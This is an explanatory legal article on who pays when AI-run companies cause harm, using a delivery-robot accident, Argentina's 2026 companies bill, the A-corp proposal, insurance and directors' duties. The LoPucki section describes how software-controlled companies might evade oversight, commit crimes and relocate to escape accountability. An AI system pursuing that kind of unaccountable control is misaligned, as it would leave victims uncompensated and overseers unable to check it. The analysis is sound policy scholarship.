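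That argument is stronger for a founder who has left a zero-member LLC. To hold a former member liable, the cyclist would have to persuade a court to pierce the veil on the ground that the founder chose how much money to leave in the company. Millon's reasoning supports the cyclist, since the founder was the last human who could have bought insurance, but without a precedent the outcome would be uncertain.

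### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw a danger beyond unpaid accident claims. He argued in a 2018 article that companies without human controllers worsen the threat from AI itself. Software can steal or extort money without a company, but it cannot easily lease a building, open a bank account or sue unless it has the lawful identity that a company provides.

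LoPucki finds four weaknesses in company law. Software can control most types of company in most countries. A company can change the law that governs it by merging or converting into a foreign one. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. They also have little reason to find out, because they compete for registration fees.

He tested the first point himself. Delaware's statute calls for a board of human directors unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, so he registered BA 230 Corporation with a clause that had an LLC manage it instead of a board. Delaware accepted the filing, and later accepted an annual tax report that named no director. This casts doubt on the common view that American corporations need human managers, although a court might not uphold the arrangement just because the state accepted the paperwork.

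Governments do compete for company registrations, which can be lucrative. Registrations brought Delaware more than a quarter of its revenue in 2005. If one state banned companies run by software, LoPucki expects founders to register elsewhere and keep trading in the same places. An English court could still order a foreign company to pay the cyclist, since courts usually judge an accident by the law of the place where it happened. But registering abroad could make it much harder for her to find out who was behind the company.

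He predicts that these companies would prosper "first and most in criminal, terrorist, and other anti-social activities". He argues that they would have no sympathy for their victims, that the threat of prison would not deter them, and that they could copy themselves into a new country for only a registration fee.

Bayern had already argued that the risk was small. He wrote that software could do nearly everything a zero-member LLC would allow if it had "a single willing collaborator" who owned an ordinary company and obeyed the program. LoPucki answers that a collaborator has scruples and friends, and can be locked up. He is right that a person can be deterred in ways software can't, but a collaborator with no money is hardly better for the cyclist than no owner at all.

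LoPucki's prediction about crime is less convincing. Most criminals want the proceeds, and a founder who gives up control of a company also gives up any secure claim to its money. If the software sends the profits back, the payments create a trail to the founder. His reasoning fits terrorists and vandals better, because they may care only that the damage happens. He offers no example of such a company committing a crime.

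### Finding out who owns a company

Governments have done more to address LoPucki's third weakness than the others. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects countries to be able to identify each company's beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. In practice, owners could easily avoid being identified. A team led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all.

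In 2018 LoPucki thought reform in the United States unlikely, and cited an estimate that an earlier disclosure bill had a 1 per cent chance of passing. Congress did pass a disclosure law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners under the Act, including those that Bayern's technique uses.

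A disclosure rule would force a zero-member LLC either to admit that no human controls it or to falsely name someone who does. LoPucki notes that people who lend their names to criminals usually confess when the police question them, so a false name would carry some risk. The Task Force's definition does not allow for the honest answer, because it assumes that every company ultimately has a human behind it. Disclosure would help the cyclist find a negligent founder, but it would not make an owner liable for the company's debts.

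## Which rules would keep someone answerable?

Legislators and scholars have proposed rules that go beyond requiring companies to disclose their owners. The proposals differ on who would pay the cyclist and when.

| Rule | Who would pay the cyclist | When the duty arises |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible person for every AI-run company | That person, if the law adds personal liability | On appointment |
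| The A-corp, a proposed company that humans own and AIs run | The company, as far as its assets go | On registration |
| Wider owner liability | Owners or controllers | When the company cannot pay |
| Minimum capital | The company, if it still has the money | On formation |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Before the robots go out |
| Directors' duty to supervise AI | The directors, usually by paying the company | When they fail to supervise |
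| A ban on AI personhood | Nobody new | Never |

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

On 29 May 2026 the government of President Javier Milei sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 companies law. Milei's proposal became known as the "non-human corporation". *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a company that could sign contracts and hold assets, with AI agents or robots running it and human shareholders optional.

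According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, a company could do business through AI agents without any employees if it put the word "Automated" in its name. Any type of company could have a single member, and one single-member company could own a share in another. The bill would also stop public registries from imposing restrictions of their own, so if Congress forgot to require a human, a registrar could not add that requirement.

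Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him in its headline as seeing no reason to think such companies would be less safe. He may be right, but even if delivery robots injured fewer people than human couriers do, someone would still have to pay for the injuries they caused.

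*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the committee's doubts concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. On 11 August Ricardo Nissen, a company lawyer, told senators that the current law needed changing but that this bill served only to limit business owners' liability. The Senate's own account, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* (Senado de la Nación), also records support from the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, who said the bill kept the controls on money laundering intact. Senator Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-chair, objected that nobody would answer for harm (La Arena, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*, 2026). The company itself would answer with whatever it owned, so his objection goes too far if taken literally, but he was right to worry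 about companies that own very little.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to incorporating AI more because of the power it could gain than because of who would compensate people for harm. In his 2024 book *Nexus*, he asked what would stop incorporated AIs from lobbying and donating to politicians, since American law already grants corporations free-speech rights. Having a human pay for the company's accidents would not remove that worry.

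### What the original bill required

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called this a radical change because, it said, the original bill had no such requirement. But six weeks earlier Stanciuc had reported that the bill's most autonomous type of company needed both a human representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability.

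The reports conflict because the bill deals with two kinds of company. One is a new type modelled on the DAO, covered by its own chapter (Articles 258 to 265). Article 260 requires its administrators to be human, and their names must go on the public register. That rule does not cover the other kind, the "Automated" company, which can be an ordinary company that runs on AI. Marval mentions no required human for it either. Stanciuc was therefore right about the DAO type, and iProfesional was right about automated companies, although its article treats the two as the same.

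The promoter's unlimited liability would be little use to the cyclist. The promoter, who signs the founding document, is liable for obligations taken on while setting the company up, but that liability ends once the company is registered. If a robot hit the cyclist a year later, she would have a claim on the company's assets. She could also claim against a human administrator who had broken the law, exceeded their powers or caused the harm deliberately, but not against one who had only been in office at the time.

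### When the responsible person is a company

Bullrich first promised that "physical" people would be responsible. She then said the board should include "at least one legal person" competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company, and iProfesional reported that either a physical or a legal person would be enough.

One argument for letting companies act as supervisors is that a specialist firm with engineers on call and a large insurance policy could supervise a fleet of robots better than one individual could, and could pay more if its supervision failed. But unless the law also set standards for the firm's money and staff, the founder could appoint a second company with £100 in the bank, leaving the cyclist no better off than a creditor of Bayern's two LLCs that own each other.

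The wording was still open in August, and iProfesional expected no vote before the second week of September. The Senate does not appear to have voted since. Milei then called Congress into an extraordinary session for December, but the companies bill is not among the eleven subjects listed in Perfil's *Milei convocó a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso* (2026). Congress may debate only those subjects, according to Diario Panorama's *El Gobierno convocó al Congreso a sesiones extraordinarias durante todo diciembre*. Unless Milei adds it to the list, the bill must wait until 2027.

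### A resident human

A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, is stricter. Every automated company would need at least one human (not another company) living in Argentina who "answers" for the lawful operation of its AI and for its duties to workers, consumers and the tax office.

The bill does not specify whether answering for the company includes paying compensation. A court might decide that the responsible human is personally liable for the cyclist's injuries, or only has to appear before the authorities and explain. The cyclist could receive up to £4.95 million more under the first reading. The bill presumes that the responsible human was diligent if the company has entered its important AI systems in a voluntary register, which suggests that the drafters had liability for fault in mind.

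It is more precise about an empty post. If the company leaves the post vacant for more than 30 days, it loses limited liability for obligations that arise during the vacancy. The directors, and any members who agreed to the vacancy or tolerated it, must pay those obligations themselves. Limited liability returns once the company appoints someone, but not for debts already incurred. This penalty gives owners a strong reason to keep the post filled. It would have no effect in a company with no members or directors, because there would be nobody to hold personally liable.

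It also doesn't deal with nominees. Salomon's six relatives satisfied a rule about the number of shareholders without having any say in the business, and a founder could satisfy this one by paying a pensioner a small monthly fee. Personal liability would make the job less attractive to anyone who owned a house. Those still willing to take it would tend to have nothing to lose, whereas the cyclist needs someone who can pay damages. A responsible human is more useful for other purposes. For example, the police could question that person, and a court could order them to switch the robots off, provided they had the means to do it.

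### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how the law can tell which AI did something. A model can run as thousands of copies at once, and the copies can split up tasks, merge their work or disappear. If an AI agent defrauds someone, a court may not be able to tell where one agent ends and the next begins.

They distinguish between thin and thick identity. An AI has thin identity if the law can trace its actions to a human, as it can trace a car to its owner by the number plate. Thick identity means sorting the AIs themselves into lasting units with reasonably stable goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision and influences what it does next. Thin identity is enough to find a defendant, but thick identity matters if AIs make so many decisions on their own that punishing the human would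 change little.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Registering its owners would supply thin identity. For thick identity, the three authors rely on incentives. An A-corp would own things that AIs need to pursue their goals, such as money and computing power, and would lose some of them whenever it paid damages. The AIs in charge would therefore avoid sharing control with AIs that had different goals or behaved recklessly. The authors predict that AIs would organise themselves into coherent units over time, and that the law would not need to decide in advance what counts as one AI.

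This would happen only under certain conditions. The AIs must have goals that last long enough for next year's losses to affect them. They must be able to tell which other AIs share those goals, although humans still struggle to establish what a model's goals are. They must also need the A-corp's resources. A damages award would deter a model less if it could get computing power elsewhere, or if its goals did not include avoiding replacement by a copy in another A-corp. The prediction also works best for AIs that are more independent than the robot company's software, which may have no goals that depend on the company's bank balance.

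With an A-corp, the cyclist would know which company to sue and which human owned it, although a nominee could hold the shares. But if the owner had limited liability, as shareholders normally do, she could still claim only against the company's £50,000. The company's incentive to prevent serious accidents would also be weak, since with £50,000 it has no more to lose from a £5 million accident than from a £50,000 one. The A-corp therefore needs a rule about money to meet claims as well as one about identity.

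### Making owners and controllers pay

Wider owner liability concerns money. A founder could avoid liability under Hansmann and Kraakman's version by giving the shares to a penniless nominee, but under LoPucki's, a founder who instructed the software would still be liable.

The lower-house bill in Argentina contains a similar provision for DAOs. If a DAO operates anonymously, with no human contact and no identifiable owners, the people who really governed it or benefited from it would be personally liable without limit. The word "benefited" could cover a founder who left every decision to the software and merely collected the profits. It could also cover a small investor who had no idea what the software was doing, and unlimited liability is a harsh penalty for that mistake.

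Either rule would still apply to a company registered abroad if the court applied the law of the place where the accident happened. Cámara de Diputados also has a clause that disregards a choice of foreign law made to escape liability to creditors. But a judgment is useful only where the owner has assets.

### Minimum capital or compulsory insurance

A founder can avoid most of these rules by making sure the person who answers for the company is poor, but a requirement to have money available before the business starts does not depend on who that person is.

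Minimum capital is the older method. An English public company must have share capital of at least £50,000, though it only needs to collect a quarter of that before trading. Private companies have no minimum. The robot company would just meet the public company minimum, so applying that rule would leave the cyclist no better off. The company could also spend its capital on wages and rent long before the accident, since the rule does not require it to keep the cash in reserve.

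In the earlier example of the £10,000 sensor and the one in 200 chance of an accident, the company would need more than £2 million in capital before an owner who can lose only that capital would save money by buying the sensor. One two-hundredth of £2 million is £10,000, the price of the sensor. Paying the cyclist in full would take £5 million, most of which would sit idle in most years.

Insurance does the same job more cheaply by pooling the risk. An insurer would charge about £25,000 a year, plus its own costs, to cover the robots without the sensor. If it could check that the sensor was fitted and working, it could charge far less, and the saving would cover the cost of the sensor. The cyclist would have a solvent defendant even if a nominee owned the company or nobody did.

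Britain already does something close to this for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle that causes an accident must compensate the victim, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to show that the developer was negligent. The Act covers only vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving, so a small delivery robot might fall outside it, but a law could extend the same approach to other machines.

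Cámara de Diputados would require automated companies to insure against harm to third parties once they passed a threshold of size or risk set by regulation. In sectors that expose third parties to particular risk, such as finance, health and construction, the authorities could require minimum capital, a guarantee or insurance.

Insurance also has gaps. Policies have limits and usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and it is unclear how an insurer would treat a fraud that an AI devised and no human intended. A fault in one widely used model could cause accidents at thousands of companies on the same day, the kind of loss insurers find hardest to pool. Some insurers are already cautious, and Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional clauses for 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. If no insurer will cover a business,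 compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on it. A ban may be right for an untested robot on a public road but would be excessive for a program that sells greeting cards.

Foreign registration is less of a problem here, as long as the duty attaches to the activity. If only English companies had to insure their robots, a founder could avoid the duty by forming a company in Wyoming. A ban on running any uninsured robot on an English street would cover the Wyoming company too, and the police could seize the robot. Software that causes purely financial harm from a server abroad is much harder to block.

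### Directors who must supervise the AI

After a trader's hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, an English judge held that directors may delegate tasks but must still supervise the people who perform them. That reasoning does not depend on the delegate being human. A director who approved every AI output without looking would probably be in breach, so the English requirement of a human director gives a person the duty to supervise the AI, as well as adding a name to the register.

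Delaware's rule is narrower. Since *Caremark* (1996), directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board would be in a similar position if it let AI run a robot fleet and never asked for accident reports, but probably not if it received reports and misjudged them.

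In both places directors owe this duty to the company, so the cyclist cannot normally enforce it herself. In an English insolvency the liquidator could sue the careless director, and any money recovered would help pay the creditors, including her. In Delaware, creditors of an insolvent corporation can bring the company's claim against its directors, but creditors of an insolvent LLC cannot. The state's Supreme Court held in *CML V v Bax* (2011) that the LLC statute reserves such claims for members and people who have taken over a member's interest. A zero-member LLC might have neither, and its operating agreement could have removed most of the managers' duties.

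Duties to supervise work best for large companies whose directors have reputations and insurance. They are a poor remedy against a nominee with no savings, though a court could at least disqualify that person from acting for another founder.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have taken another approach and declared that an AI cannot be a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI, bodies of water and plants, among other things.

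These laws address a real concern, that a developer might blame its product and tell the victim to sue the software. But they would not help the cyclist, because they don't add a defendant or put any money in the robot company's account.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and would make the owner or user of an AI responsible for the harm it causes. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it before the session ends in December 2026.

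The bar on holding office would stop a founder from openly naming an AI as manager, but the founder could comply by appointing a human nominee who followed the AI's instructions. A company formed in another state would normally follow that state's rules about who may manage it. The liability clause would not help the cyclist if the founder used Bayern's technique, which involves transferring the software to the LLC before leaving. The LLC would then own the AI, so she would still have a claim only against the LLC.

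### The cost to ordinary businesses

Most companies that use AI to make decisions will never injure anyone, yet each of these rules would burden them. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, told the Argentine senators that founders were already leaving the country because laws such as Delaware's suited business better. If Argentina required every online shop that used an AI agent to have a resident human and an insurance policy, more founders would probably leave. Governments that compete for company registrations will be tempted to require less.

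In response, the lower-house bill exempted smaller ventures from compulsory insurance. That is understandable, since a fixed cost is hardest on a small firm. But a small firm is also the least able to pay for an accident, and the robot company, with its £50,000, might well qualify for the exemption. An exemption based on how much harm a business could do would cover the online shop but not the robot company. Regulators would have to judge the danger of each kind of activity, which is slower than counting a company's sales, but motor insurance already works this way. A person with one old van must insure it before driving it on the road, however little the business earns.
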